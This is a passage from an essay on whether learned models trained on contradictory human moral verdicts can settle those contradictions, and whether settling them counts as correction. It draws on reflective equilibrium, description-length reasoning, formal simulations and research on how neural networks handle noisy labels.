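# Can a learned moral model correct inconsistent human judgments by making them cohere?

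## What would it mean for a model to correct inconsistent moral judgments?

People make moral judgments that conflict, and moral philosophers usually treat a conflict as a reason to revise something. In their best-known account of how to revise, reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts judgments about cases and general principles to each other until they fit. Training a model on many human judgments looks similar, because the model has to fit them with one set of parameters. Where the judgments contradict each other, the model may be unable to match them all. It is an open question whether trained models resolve such contradictions and, if they do, whether their answers are better than the judgments they were trained on.

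Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, put the same case to 82 people repeatedly over two weeks. One kidney is available for two patients. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from it, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years, could work 40 hours and is obese. Suppose a participant chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday. Each choice is a verdict, meaning a judgment that a particular act or option is right, wrong, better or worse. If nothing relevant changed between the two days, the verdicts cannot both be right.

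A learner that receives both verdicts could keep both, either by storing them separately or by predicting that this person picks A about half the time. It could also discard one as a slip, or find a difference between the two occasions that accounts for both. Some difference nearly always exists, because the researchers shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left. A learner with access to the screen layout might therefore predict both verdicts perfectly, but nobody would accept the layout as a reason to give someone a kidney. The switches were not obviously misclicks either, since a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

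The best option depends on why the person switched. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, and more often when some features favored one patient and others favored the other. Some participants' answers changed as they came to rely on fewer features, while other participants' changes looked random. A learner should drop Monday's verdict if Thursday's comes from a considered change of mind, but drop Thursday's if the participant was just tired that day.

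### Four kinds of conflict

In the kidney example, one person judges the same case differently on two occasions. People also change their verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas, where an agent can sacrifice some people to save others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people about the same acts three times, 6–8 days apart. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8–20% switched between "should" and "should not".

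People's moral judgments can change with wording as well as with time. The standard example is valence framing, in which people judge differently when a description counts lives saved than when it counts lives lost. McDonald, Graves and colleagues examine it in a meta-analysis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, found in six studies with 719 participants that people can even reverse which of two acts they judge more moral, depending on how the experimenter asks. Much of the older evidence is weaker than it looks, because earlier framing experiments gave each wording to a different group and so could not count the individuals who would contradict themselves. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, gave both wordings to the same people for this reason. Yes-or-no labels would miss some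 effects of framing because, as Andow notes in *Reliable but not home free?*, framing can alter how strongly a person holds a verdict even when the verdict stays the same.

A person's verdict can also conflict with a principle they accept. John Rawls gave an example in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). People often blame others for traits of character that the others could not have changed by choice. Many of them also accept that nobody deserves moral condemnation for such traits. Rawls observed that when someone points out the conflict, these people frequently decide that the blame was mistaken.

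Cyclic rankings are harder to spot, since no two verdicts in the cycle contradict each other. Suppose three patients are ranked on years gained, waiting time and dependents. X comes first, second and third on these features, Y comes second, third and first, and Z comes third, first and second. A person who always favours the patient who ranks higher on two of the three features will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. This breaks transitivity, the condition that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. The person follows a short rule without exception, so a model could learn the rule compactly and still reproduce the whole inconsistent cycle.

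People can disagree with each other without any of them being inconsistent. In the case of patients A and B above, the verdicts split almost evenly, with 52.9% for A and 47.1% for B. Yet individual participants gave their own more frequent answer 86.4% of the time on average, so most of the split lay between people with fairly settled and opposite views. On the easy cases in the same study, agreement between participants and the stability of each participant's answers were both about 99%. If a developer pools the verdicts and removes the names, the data will contain opposite labels for the same case, and no one will be able to tell from it whether two people disagreed or one person changed their answer.

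### Reflective equilibrium

The idea of settling such conflicts by mutual adjustment began in the philosophy of logic. In 1955, Nelson Goodman asked what justifies the rules of inference. He answered that people amend a rule when it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference when it violates a rule they are unwilling to amend (quoted in Kauppinen and Hirvelä, 2022, *Reflective Equilibrium*). Goodman granted that this is circular but held that the circularity is harmless, because the only justification rules and inferences can have is their agreement with each other.

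Rawls brought the procedure into ethics and named it. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) starts from considered judgments, which people make under conditions favourable to judging well. These exclude verdicts given with hesitation, in fear or anger, or with something to gain. His 1951 paper set a much stricter filter, admitting only judgments on real conflicts of interest that competent judges repeat at other times and share with one another. Neither kidney verdict would pass. A developer who applied this filter to training data would delete most of the contradictions beforehand and leave the model little to settle. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* observes that many mutually contradictory judgments often survive looser filters, and the adjustment is there to deal with them.

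When a principle conflicts with a considered judgment, either can be revised. Rawls calls some convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, "provisional fixed points". Any acceptable principle has to match them, though they too can be revised. The process ends when principles and judgments agree, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. It is reflective because the person knows which principles their judgments follow and where those principles come from. (Rawls derives his from an imagined contract between people who do not know their own place in society, but the method does not require this.) The equilibrium may not last, since a new case can upset it.

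In the narrow version of the method, a person considers only principles that already roughly match the judgments, and smooths out irregularities. In the wide version, the person considers every plausible rival principle and the arguments for it, and may end up with a very different moral outlook. Rawls thought moral philosophy needs the wide version but doubted that anyone could complete it. *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (Daniels, 2010), an essay from 1979, argues that a theory made up only of judgments and principles cannot justify either unless the judgments are given special authority. Daniels therefore added background theories, such as theories of what persons are or how societies work, which can support a principle for reasons other than its fit with the judgments.

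Kauppinen and Hirvelä imagine a person, Oona, who believes that hard work deserves a reward, that respect for people rules out interfering with their harmless economic choices, and that taxes should provide a good life for everyone. She also believes that nobody is really responsible for what they do. A roughly utilitarian principle, on which a just distribution maximises total well-being, fits nearly all of these beliefs if she gives up the ones about reward and interference. A roughly Rawlsian principle, with fair opportunity and rules that favour the worst-off, fits if she keeps those two beliefs in modified form and accepts that taxes should pay only for education and health care. Both resulting sets of beliefs are coherent, so consistency alone cannot decide between them. Oona chooses the Rawlsian one because she is more confident in her ethical beliefs than in her metaphysical ones.

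### Training on verdicts

To train a model on verdicts, developers start with a file in which each row describes a case and gives someone's verdict on it, called the label. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns a description into a probability for each possible verdict. A training program computes a penalty for the mismatch between these probabilities and the labels, changes the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats. Developers then test the model on cases they held back from training.

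Keswani and colleagues fitted a very small model of this sort, a logistic model, to each participant's 60 verdicts from a session. Their patients differed on eight features, and such a model can be written as

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + β₈(A₈ − B₈)

where P(A) is the probability that the participant chooses patient A, A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, and β₁ is the weight of that feature. Eight weights have to serve sixty verdicts. If the program raises the weight on waiting time to fit Monday's verdict, the prediction shifts in every other comparison where waiting times differ. This is a simple case of coherence pressure: whatever in training or reasoning favours one compact, mutually supporting set of answers over a list of separate ones. Part of the coherence here comes from the researchers' choice of formula. It gives each patient a single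 score, so it cannot represent the cycle of X, Y and Z whatever the participant says.

This kind of pressure does not necessarily remove a contradiction. Suppose the file contains the same case ten times, labelled A eight times and B twice. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. For these ten entries alone, the total penalty is lowest when P(A) = 0.8. The model then reproduces the person's inconsistency as a frequency, and its answers are consistent only if somebody decides to take the more likely option every time. A large neural network with billions of parameters can also keep contradictory judgments through memorisation, which means storing the label of a single training case without any rule that covers it.

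*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the training of language models to reflective equilibrium. Developers first train these models on large amounts of text, then adjust them with example answers and human choices between answers. The paper likens these data to considered judgments and the resulting behaviour to moral principles. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) accepts that the analogy is useful but denies that optimisation amounts to reflective equilibrium, because optimisation pursues a fixed, formally specified objective, while a person seeking equilibrium revises both their principles and their judgments.

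The objection seems right about ordinary training, in which the labels never change and a "revised" verdict is only a case where the model's answer differs from its label. Some formal models of reflective equilibrium do allow relabelling, and Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe one that resembles the training of a simple classifier. A low penalty also doesn't show that the model has any statement of its principles, so the reflective half of the definition may be missing. The proposal can do without the full analogy, but the adjustment must happen and be more than a formality. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, point out two trivial ways to make theory and judgments agree. One is to pick any theory and change every judgment to fit it, and the other is to declare any coherent set of one's judgments to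 be the theory. A model that answers "A" to everything does the first, and one that memorises its training file comes close to the second, except that it also keeps the contradictions.

### Three claims

The proposal that a learned model can correct human moral judgment bundles together three claims.

1. The pressure claim: training on verdicts exerts coherence pressure.
2. The settlement claim: this pressure resolves contradictions among the verdicts, so that the model gives one consistent set of answers.
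3. The truth claim: the answers it settles on are nearer the truth than the verdicts it started from.

The pressure claim fails if a network memorises the verdicts. It can hold while the settlement claim fails. For example, a model might learn a compact rule for most cases and store the rest as exceptions, or it might learn that people answer one way when asked about lives saved and the other way when asked about lives lost. Both claims can hold while the truth claim fails. If most of the people who supplied the verdicts share a prejudice, the most compact rule may be that prejudice, and the model may override the few verdicts that were right.

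These claims need different evidence. Experiments on networks can provide evidence about pressure and settlement, because researchers can put contradictions into the training data and examine the outputs. The truth claim also needs a standard of truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports a theoretical and experimental link between reflective equilibrium in language models and greater accuracy, which is among the most direct statements of the general idea in the literature. But researchers can measure accuracy only where someone already knows the right answers, and ethics has no agreed set of them.

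### What "correct" could mean

Moral realism, as used here, is the view that there are moral truths that verdicts can get right or wrong. To a realist, either A has the better claim to the kidney, or B does, or their claims are equal, and the participant's wavering doesn't change which of these is true. A model corrects the participant if its settled answers match such facts more often than the original verdicts did. It could do so without anyone being able to tell. Knight notes in *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that some defenders of the method are realists who think it can provide evidence of objective moral truth.

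An anti-realist denies that there are truths of this sort but can still call some ways of resolving an inconsistency better than others. For a constructivist, a verdict is correct if it follows from principles that people would choose under fair conditions. Rawls holds that on such a view, the people who choose the principles also decide how simple the moral facts are. A model's compactness would then count in its favour only if those people wanted simplicity. Whether anti-realists have special reason to want it is a separate dispute.

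Rawls also made a more modest proposal in a 1974 paper, which Kauppinen and Hirvelä discuss. He suggested setting moral truth aside and studying the moral conceptions that people hold, or would hold under suitable conditions. Knight quotes his description of the method as "a kind of psychology". On this reading, a model's answer is correct if it matches what the person would think after reflection. Researchers can at least try to check this by showing the participant Monday's verdict, Thursday's verdict and the model's answer with the rule behind it, and asking which still seems right. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* already contains a similar test, in which a principle gains support when people see that it conflicts with one of their judgments and feel that the judgment was wrong. Preferably, the error can also be explained, for example by a false belief or a narrow bias.

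A realist would find the result interesting but not decisive, because people can keep endorsing a mistake however long they reflect. Suppose a model turns a society's scattered prejudices into one consistent rule, and everyone there approves of the rule on reflection. The model has corrected their verdicts by the psychological standard, but by the realist's standard it may have overridden the judgments of the only people who were right.

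## How can one compact model settle a contradiction?

When a verdict does not fit a model's rules, a learner can count the verdict as a mistake, or it can add an exception to the rules that covers it. Description length puts both options on one scale. It is the number of bits needed to state a model M plus the number of bits needed to state the data D given the model:

L(M) + L(D|M)

The first part covers the rules and any exceptions. The second covers the corrections needed to recover every verdict in the file from those rules. A learner that minimises the total number of bits adds an exception only if stating the exception takes fewer bits than it removes from the corrections.

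### The price of an exception

Suppose that each verdict departs from the rule with probability e, independently of the others. This is random error, meaning wrong labels that follow no pattern a learner could predict. The shortest code spends −log₂ p bits on an event of probability p, so a verdict that fits the rule costs −log₂(1 − e) bits and a misfit costs −log₂ e. Bringing one misfit under an exception therefore saves

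−log₂ e + log₂(1 − e) = log₂((1 − e)/e) bits.

With e = 0.1, a verdict that fits the rule takes 0.15 bits to encode and a misfit takes 3.32, so an exception saves 3.17 bits for each misfit it turns into a fit. In a file that covers 1,024 different cases, naming one case takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, which is roughly the length of an exception for that case. Three misfits would save only 9.5 bits, so the exception needs at least four verdicts in its favor. If verdicts err more often, each one is weaker evidence. With e = 0.3, the saving falls to 1.22 bits per verdict, and the same exception needs at least nine. Verdicts that agree with the rule would become misfits under the exception, so these thresholds apply to the number of verdicts for the exception minus the number against it.

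Suppose a file holds 200 verdicts on kidney cases, and 180 of them fit the rule "choose the patient who would gain more years", which takes 20 bits to state. With e = 0.1, the total is 20 + 180 × 0.15 + 20 × 3.32, or about 114 bits, against 200 bits for listing the verdicts one by one. Six of the 20 verdicts that don't fit favour a patient with young children, and no verdict in the file goes the other way in such a case. An exception for parents takes 10 bits to state but saves 19 bits on those six verdicts, so the total falls to about 105. Another three of the 20 favour a patient who once donated a kidney. An exception for donors would also take 10 bits but would save only 9.5, so the learner leaves it out and treats the three verdicts as errors.

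That result is fragile because it depends on fixing e at 0.1, and a learner could instead estimate e from the file. Once the exception for parents is in place, only 14 of the 200 verdicts are misfits, which puts e at 0.07 and the saving per misfit at 3.7 bits. An exception for donors would then save more than 11 bits on its three verdicts, which is more than it takes to state. Nobody has given a new reason for or against favouring donors. The model now fits the rest of the file better, so three misfits in the same direction look less like chance.

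The calculation depends on how many verdicts don't fit the model, not on why people gave them. It also depends on the language the learner uses to state its rules. If the file already has a column for past donation, the exception might take 4 bits instead of 10, and two verdicts would be enough to justify it. If the file doesn't record past donation, no number of verdicts can produce the exception. The shortest description still contains the contradiction, because the corrections in L(D|M) list every misfit. The model settles the contradiction only if someone uses the answers from M and ignores the corrections.

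Choosing the shortest description is close to choosing the most probable theory. If a learner gives a model of length L(M) a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L(M)), the model with the smallest total description length is also the most probable one given the verdicts. Dellsén's *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium* defines reflective equilibrium similarly. A person reaches it when they accept, or are prepared to accept, exactly the claims that follow from whichever maximally comprehensive theory is most probable by their own degrees of belief. Those claims are consistent even if the person's initial judgments were not. Dellsén describes this end state but not how a person reaches it.

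### A formal model of the adjustment

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) define reflective equilibrium and specify the steps for reaching it precisely enough for a computer to run them. They simulate a person who can accept, deny or leave open each sentence on a fixed list. The person's commitments are the sentences they accept and the negations of those they deny, and can be verdicts or general principles. Commitments cannot include both a sentence and its negation, but they can conflict through what they imply. The theory is a separate set of sentences, called principles, and must be fully consistent.

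Their examples use seven sentences without any content. The following kidney case, invented here to make the examples readable, has the same logical structure. The first sentence is a years rule (the kidney goes to the patient who would gain more years), and the second is a waiting rule (it goes to the patient who has waited longer). Each of the other five is a judgment that the first patient in one pair should get the kidney.

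| Pair | Gains more years | Has waited longer | Years rule picks | Waiting rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Equal | First | Neither |
| 2 | First | Second | First | Second |
| 3 | First | First | First | First |
| 4 | Second | First | Second | First |
| 5 | Equal | First | Neither | First |

The simulated person tries to maximise a weighted sum:

Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

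The weights add up to 1, and in the main examples they are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. Each of the three measures has the form 1 − x², where x is a measure of failure:

- For account, x counts one point for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every implication of the theory that the person has not accepted. The sum is divided by the number of sentences, here seven.
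- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from the theory.
- For faithfulness, x is the number of initial commitments that the person has since dropped or reversed, again divided by seven.

Starting from the initial commitments, the person picks the theory that gives the highest Z. They then hold that theory fixed, pick the commitments that give the highest Z, and keep alternating between the two steps. If several new options tie, the program chooses one at random. The process stops at a fixed point, where neither step changes anything. It always reaches one because Z never falls and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

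In Beisbart and colleagues' case B, the person accepts the waiting rule and also favours the first patient in pairs 1, 2 and 3. These commitments conflict over pair 2, where the second patient has waited longer. At the fixed point the person has adopted the years rule, kept all three verdicts and rejected the waiting rule. The published formulas give this state a Z of 0.998. Keeping the waiting rule would have meant reversing the verdict on pair 2 and dropping the one on pair 1, for a Z of 0.992. Each rule decides four pairs, so the waiting rule is no weaker as a principle than the years rule. The person rejects it because doing so gives up one initial commitment, while keeping it would give up two.

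In case C, the person favours the first patient in all five pairs and accepts neither rule. These commitments are consistent, but no single principle on the list covers them. The simulation ran as follows, with Z calculated from the formulas:

1. The person adopts the waiting rule as a principle and adds the verdict on pair 1 as a second principle (Z = 0.970).
2. They reverse their verdict on pair 2 and accept everything else that follows from the theory (0.987).
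3. They remove the verdict on pair 1 from the theory, which leaves one principle (0.991).
4. They drop the verdict on pair 1 from their commitments as well (0.992).

At the first step, the years rule with a separate verdict on pair 5 would have scored just as well, and the program chose between the two at random. The other choice leads to an equally good equilibrium that gives the opposite answers on pairs 2 and 4. So the same commitments and weights can lead to opposite verdicts on those two pairs by chance.

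In the fourth step, the person gives up the verdict on pair 1 only because no principle in the theory implies it. This matters for the proposal that coherence corrects moral judgment, because the verdict contradicts nothing. The two patients have waited equally long, so the waiting rule doesn't apply. Under the formulas, the person drops the verdict only if account weighs more than three times as much as faithfulness, and here the ratio is barely above three (0.35 to 0.10). If faithfulness had weighed 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, the person would have kept the verdict as a commitment that the theory doesn't explain.

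The separate principle for pair 1 works like an exception in the description-length arithmetic. Adding it improves the score at the first step, when the theory fits badly, but not at the third, because squaring makes the penalty for a single misfit very small once everything else fits. By contrast, a learner that minimises description length and estimates its own error rate penalises a misfit more heavily the better everything else fits, as the verdicts about donors showed. Both are reasonable ways to make coherence pressure exact, but they imply different treatments of an isolated verdict in an otherwise tidy set.

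Beisbart and colleagues ran two sets of 500 simulations to see how often the process works. In the first, they kept the weights and the logical structure and drew the initial commitments at random. In 95% of these runs, the fixed point was a global optimum, meaning that no other combination of theory and commitments had a higher Z. Of these optima, 75% were full equilibria, in which the theory implies every commitment and nothing else. In the second set, they used the initial commitments from their worked examples and drew the weights at random, and the figures fell to 88% and 65%. All the simulations used seven sentences. Z also doesn't measure truth, because its three component measures compare the person's sentences only with each other or with the person's initial commitments.

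### How far the process moves people

Critics have long objected that reflective equilibrium only tidies up what a person already believed. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, tested this on 11,250 simulated set-ups by comparing the formal model with two deliberately conservative procedures. The first finds the smallest set of principles that generates the initial commitments and accepts whatever follows from those principles. The second keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random. When account and systematicity received most of the weight, the formal model changed the commitments more than the first procedure and preserved fewer inconsistencies than the second. With the other setting of the weights, it did worse on both.

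Whether the method is conservative therefore depends on numbers someone has to choose. Its test for bad inputs is also narrow, because it detects only inconsistency. A prejudice that fits with a person's other commitments would pass, which is one form of the "garbage in, garbage out" objection.

In *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel (2023) explored the weights on a much larger scale, running 276,000 set-ups. On average, 74% of the globally optimal fixed points were full equilibria when account weighed more than faithfulness, compared with 13% when it did not. The lower figure makes sense because a person who holds tightly to their starting verdicts will keep some that no theory implies. Freivogel also found that the measure of systematicity is flawed, because it gives any theory with a single principle the top score, whether the principle implies fifty verdicts or none. Description length handles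 this better, because a rule that predicts nothing makes the total description longer.

*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024) tested the original model and three variants. All four did satisfactorily on consistency, but full equilibria made up a rather low share of each one's results. According to the paper, no general verdict on the variants is possible because their behaviour depends so much on the weights and the set-up. I find the consistency result more useful for judging whether a compact model can settle a contradiction. Removing contradictions seems much easier than arriving at a theory that explains everything a person still believes.

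### Whether different people reach the same equilibrium

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) applies the formal model to a moral example. A person starts with three mutually consistent verdicts: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and a bystander on a bridge must not push a man into the trolley's path to save five. The list contains one general principle, that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle implies the first and third verdicts but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the simulated person adopts the principle and reverses the verdict on diverting the trolley. The result depends heavily on who wrote the list, because it contains no principle that permits diverting the trolley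 and forbids pushing the man.

Freivogel then generated 13,000 random logical structures and gave each one two random sets of initial commitments. Of the 26,000 set-ups, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those reached exactly one. In 2,444 structures, each set of commitments led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 648 structures, or about 27%. Compatibility, a weaker kind of agreement in which someone could hold both sets of commitments without contradiction, rose from 7% of the starting pairs to 31% of the pairs of equilibria.

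In a further 30 structures, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments. The full equilibria contained a median of 22 different sets of commitments per structure, so the process greatly limits which verdicts a person can hold together. But without a fixed starting point it does not rule out any single verdict, because for every sentence in every structure, some starting point led to an equilibrium that included the sentence and another led to one that included its denial.

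Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found even less agreement using a different design. Their simulated people consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case and a tolerance for how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the principle, the person can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. The rules guarantee that each person reaches an equilibrium. But unless the ten people in a group started with a lot in common, they ended up in close to ten different equilibria on average.

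A shared starting principle helped, but the groups still split further as the number of intuitions grew, because each conflict gave two people another chance to respond differently. They agreed well only when they also shared their strategies, their ranking of features, the proportion of cases they had intuitions about and the order of the cases. This result may not carry over to training, because the simulated people never reconsider a case once they have classified it, while a training program can go through the same cases many times.

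### Comparing equilibrium with training

Training programs often minimise a sum that resembles description length:

loss = Σ −log P(label given case) + λ × complexity

The first term penalises mismatch with the labels. For a model that predicts probabilities, it equals L(D|M) when measured in bits. The second term might be the sum of the squared parameters, and λ sets how much it counts. Even without such a term, training may favour simple solutions because of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn functions with short descriptions when several fit the data.

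| Part of Z | Closest part of training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Penalty for mismatch with the labels | Commitments can change, but labels stay fixed |
| Systematicity | Complexity term or simplicity bias | Z counts principles, while training has only parameters |
| Faithfulness | No separate term | With fixed labels there is no change to penalise |
| The three weights | λ | λ trades fit against complexity only |

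If a person could never revise their initial commitments, faithfulness would stay at its maximum, and only account and systematicity would affect the choice of theory. Ordinary training resembles this half of the process because it fits a model to the verdicts without revising them.

One could also treat the model's own answers as its current commitments, but equilibrium would then be too easy to reach to be worth much. The mismatch with the labels would measure faithfulness, and training does revise a commitment whenever an answer departs from its label. But the answers always follow from the parameters, so account is perfect from the beginning. Even a network with random parameters would have principles and judgments in complete agreement.

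Ordinary training also lacks explicit principles. The simulated person can see that the waiting rule reverses the verdict on pair 2 and reject the rule for that reason. A large network's parameters contain no written rule that someone could accept or reject in this way. A language model can write out a principle when asked, but that principle may not be what produces its answers.

Developers could add the missing step of revising the data. They could fit a model, relabel the verdicts that fit worst, and fit it again, with a penalty for each changed label to keep the model from simply rewriting the dataset. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* goes further, with a learning-based account of reflective equilibrium and algorithms that run on language models. Relabelling would make training more like reflective equilibrium, but it would also introduce the formal model's problems, including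 the choice of weights and the loss of verdicts that contradict nothing.

Background theories are harder to add. The formal model mostly leaves them out too, although Beisbart and colleagues suggest including a fixed theory that the commitments and principles may not contradict. A theory of what can count as a reason would stop a learner from explaining kidney verdicts by the screen layout. Given only the verdicts, a learner optimized only for a short description will use the layout if it predicts them well.

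In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Matthew Brophy claims that the methods developers use on language models already come close to wide reflective equilibrium. One of his main examples is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to a written list of principles. Brophy compares these rounds of criticism to the back-and-forth between principles and judgments, and adversarial testing to the search for counterexamples.

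Brophy uses the comparison to identify what is missing. If the constitution stays fixed, a conflict between a principle and a firm judgment can change the model's answer but never the principle. Brophy also grants that the designers do the reflecting and aim more for acceptable behaviour than for justified moral beliefs.

Brophy also places the constitution among both the moral principles and the background theories. This is a problem because background theories are supposed to support the principles from outside, and a document cannot give itself outside support. The whole arrangement of developers, constitution and model is a better candidate for reflective equilibrium. The model works out what a set of principles implies across many cases, and the developers decide whether to accept those answers or rewrite the principles and train the model again.

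## What do neural networks do with contradictory labels?

A learner that minimises description length counts some verdicts as errors and leaves them out of its rules. By contrast, a neural network's response to conflicting verdicts depends first on whether they are attached to the same input. If the data contain ten identical copies of a case, the network must give all ten the same answer, even if their labels conflict. If the copies differ at all, for example in which patient appeared on the left, a large enough network can reproduce each one's label.

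### The same case with different labels

Suppose n entries are identical and k of them carry the label A. The network gives A some probability p, which has to be the same for every entry. The usual logarithmic penalty, called cross-entropy, then comes to:

C(p) = −k ln p − (n − k) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −k/p + (n − k)/(1 − p). It is negative when p is below k/n and positive when p is above it, so the penalty is lowest at p = k/n, a result called frequency matching. With seven verdicts for A and three for B, the best output is 0.7, for a total penalty of 6.1. A network that gave A a probability of 0.99 would incur a penalty of 13.9, because each of the three B verdicts would add 4.6.

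Extra parameters and longer training don't change this result. Developers who score the model by its agreement with further verdicts from the same source have a reason to take the likelier answer every time. At 70/30, always answering A agrees with 70% of new verdicts, while drawing answers at random in the same proportions agrees with only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). But then a majority vote settles the case, and the model's compactness plays no part. The vote also hides how close the split was, since the kidney case that divided people almost evenly would still come out as A every time.

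A different penalty would have trained the network to predict the majority label with certainty. If the penalty for each entry were one minus the probability given to its label, the total for the ten entries would be 7(1 − p) + 3p = 7 − 4p, which is lowest at p = 1. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) lists a penalty of this kind, mean absolute error, among the established remedies for noisy labels. Whether a network's output reflects the disagreement or only the majority label can therefore depend on one line of the training code.

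### Slightly different cases

Verdicts from different days usually differ in some recorded detail, which a network can use to fit them all, even when they are inconsistent. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For 60 verdicts on distinct kidney cases, each described by eight differences between the patients, that comes to 128 parameters, while large language models have billions.

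Their experiments showed that ordinary training finds such parameters. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters learned to reproduce all 50,000 random labels, but scored only 9.8% on new images, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again reproduced every training label but classified 85.8% of new images correctly. When only some labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. A perfect fit to the training verdicts is therefore no evidence of whether a model has found a rule.

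Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn differently from real data than from noise. They trained 100 networks from different random starting points for a single pass through the data. With real images, many examples were classified correctly by nearly all the networks or by almost none, which suggests that the networks had all learned the same simple patterns. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards.

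*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The trained network still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly. Frequency matching helps explain this. If the 100 random labels are spread evenly over ten digits, about ten of them are right by chance, so the correct digit gets about 11 labels and each other digit gets about 10. A network needs a lot of data to detect such a small difference, and the method did require larger data sets. The result also depends on the errors being random, since 100 labels that all gave the same wrong digit would have far outnumbered the correct one.

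### Simplicity bias

For any training set, a large network can represent an enormous number of functions that fit every label but differ on other inputs. Most of these functions would be useless on new cases. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied why training tends to find the useful ones, using a setting small enough to analyse in full. Each input was a string of seven zeros and ones and each output was a zero or a one, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions.

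They first set a network's parameters at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function f fell exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here a and b are constants, and K(f) measures how short the list of 128 outputs can be made by compressing it. A function that always outputs zero has a very low K, while one whose outputs look random has a high K.

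The probability has to fall this steeply because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 would together be about a million (2^20) times as likely as the simplest ones.

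Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range, and trained networks on half of the inputs until they fitted every training label. On the other half, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. In the examples the researchers examined closely, the strongly biased network also tended to learn a function simpler than the target. A strongly biased network would therefore probably oversimplify a complicated moral theory on cases it had not seen, even if every verdict in its training data was correct.

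However, it would not overrule any verdict in that file, because the bias in these experiments operated only among functions that already fitted all the training labels. For this reason, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distinguish this bias from regularisation, which gives up some fit for simplicity, as the description-length learner does when it leaves out an exception. A network that trains until it fits every label has in effect added every exception, however many bits that takes. Simplicity affects only how it adds them and what it predicts for new cases.

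Sterkenburg and colleagues, following Bartlett and others, describe the learned function as the sum of a simple part and a spiky part. The simple part might favour whichever patient would gain more years of life. The spiky part is close to zero almost everywhere but jumps at the cases where someone judged otherwise. Most new cases miss the spikes, so the exceptions do little harm. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that no known theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function with success on new data, so a bias towards simple functions helps only where the data happen to suit it.

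Mingard and colleagues tested the bias toward simple functions on data with wrong labels. They trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images with none, 25% or 50% of the labels corrupted, again until the networks fitted all the labels. The more strongly biased networks did better on new images, but their advantage shrank as the corruption increased. Contradictory labels make the function that fits them more complex, so the bias helps less.

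### Rules and exceptions in one network

If a network contains both a rule and a store of exceptions, researchers should be able to find them separately. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for them in small language models they trained to add four-digit numbers. The training set had 40,000 sums, and in 5% of them every digit of the answer was wrong. One entry might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

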